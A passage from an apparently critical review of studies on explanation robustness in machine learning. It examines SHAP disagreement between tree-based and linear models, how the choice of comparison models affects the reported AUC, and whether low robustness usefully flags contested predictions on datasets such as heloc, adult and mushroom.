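*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs by comparing the SHAP explanations of models with identical predictions. In more than a third of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Models of the same kind usually agreed well, but tree-based and linear models did not agree well with each other. One reason is that a feature's SHAP score in a linear model depends only on that feature's own value,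 while in a tree it can also depend on the values of other features. In one example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanation for one is mainly prior convictions and for the other mainly age.

This is a particular problem for the 2025 study, which deliberately combined different kinds of model. If the models' explanations differ, the average may not describe any of the models. It could still be useful to someone who decides by a vote of all three models, but not to someone who has deployed only the neural network and wants to know which features it relies on.

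Agreement doesn't mean the prediction is right, either. The first version of *Can you trust your explanations?* (2024) counted how often the three networks were all correct and how often they all made the same mistake. All three predicted the same wrong class for 37.3% of the wines with robust explanations. On heloc the share was 17.5%. The AUC counts these shared mistakes in favour of the explanation, just like correct predictions.

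The label also depends on which other models the researchers choose. On the adult dataset, k-NN alone differed from the other two models on 100 of the 198 contested points, and it was the least accurate of the three on the training data. The neural network's AUC on adult therefore largely measures whether its explanations are less stable where k-NN's prediction differs from the other two. Replacing k-NN with another model would change that AUC without changing the neural network or its explanations.

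### Flagging contested predictions

What a high AUC does support is that low robustness can serve as a warning that other models would predict something else. In the 2024 study, at a threshold of 0.80 and with the ensemble and medoid copies, these were the shares of contested points:

| Dataset | Contested among robust points | Contested among non-robust points |
|---|---|---|
| Heloc | 17.8% | 43.6% |
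| Adult | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Bank | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Ocean | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| White wine | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Cancer | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Beans | 4.7% | 4.4% |

A lender who reviewed the 140 heloc cases with non-robust explanations would find 61 of the 125 contested cases, compared with about 35 in a random sample of 140. The warning would be useless for beans and cancer at this threshold.

The warning would fail on the mushroom data. It would flag 395 of the 400 mushrooms for non-robust explanations, even though the networks agreed on all 400 and classified them correctly. The AUC can't be used to detect this failure because it is undefined for this dataset. Vascotto and colleagues say that a threshold chosen for this dataset would be lower than 0.80. The first version of the study found robust explanations for 276 of the 400 mushrooms at 0.80, so the number of warnings also depends heavily on how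 robustness is computed.

In practice, the researchers also predict a new data point's robustness from that of similar points, and call the new point uncertain if its own robustness reaches the threshold but the predicted value doesn't. This applied to 9.2% of the points on heloc. The ROC analysis doesn't include this check, so the AUCs don't show whether it helps.

A user who already has all three models can compare their predictions to see which ones are contested, and so doesn't need robustness as a warning. That includes anyone who computes the averaged explanation of the 2025 study. Robustness could be useful to someone with a single network, but it takes about 100 altered copies and up to three attribution methods per prediction. The network already outputs a predicted probability, and a value close to 50% may point to many of the same cases. Robustness would justify the extra computation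 only if it found contested predictions that the probability misses.
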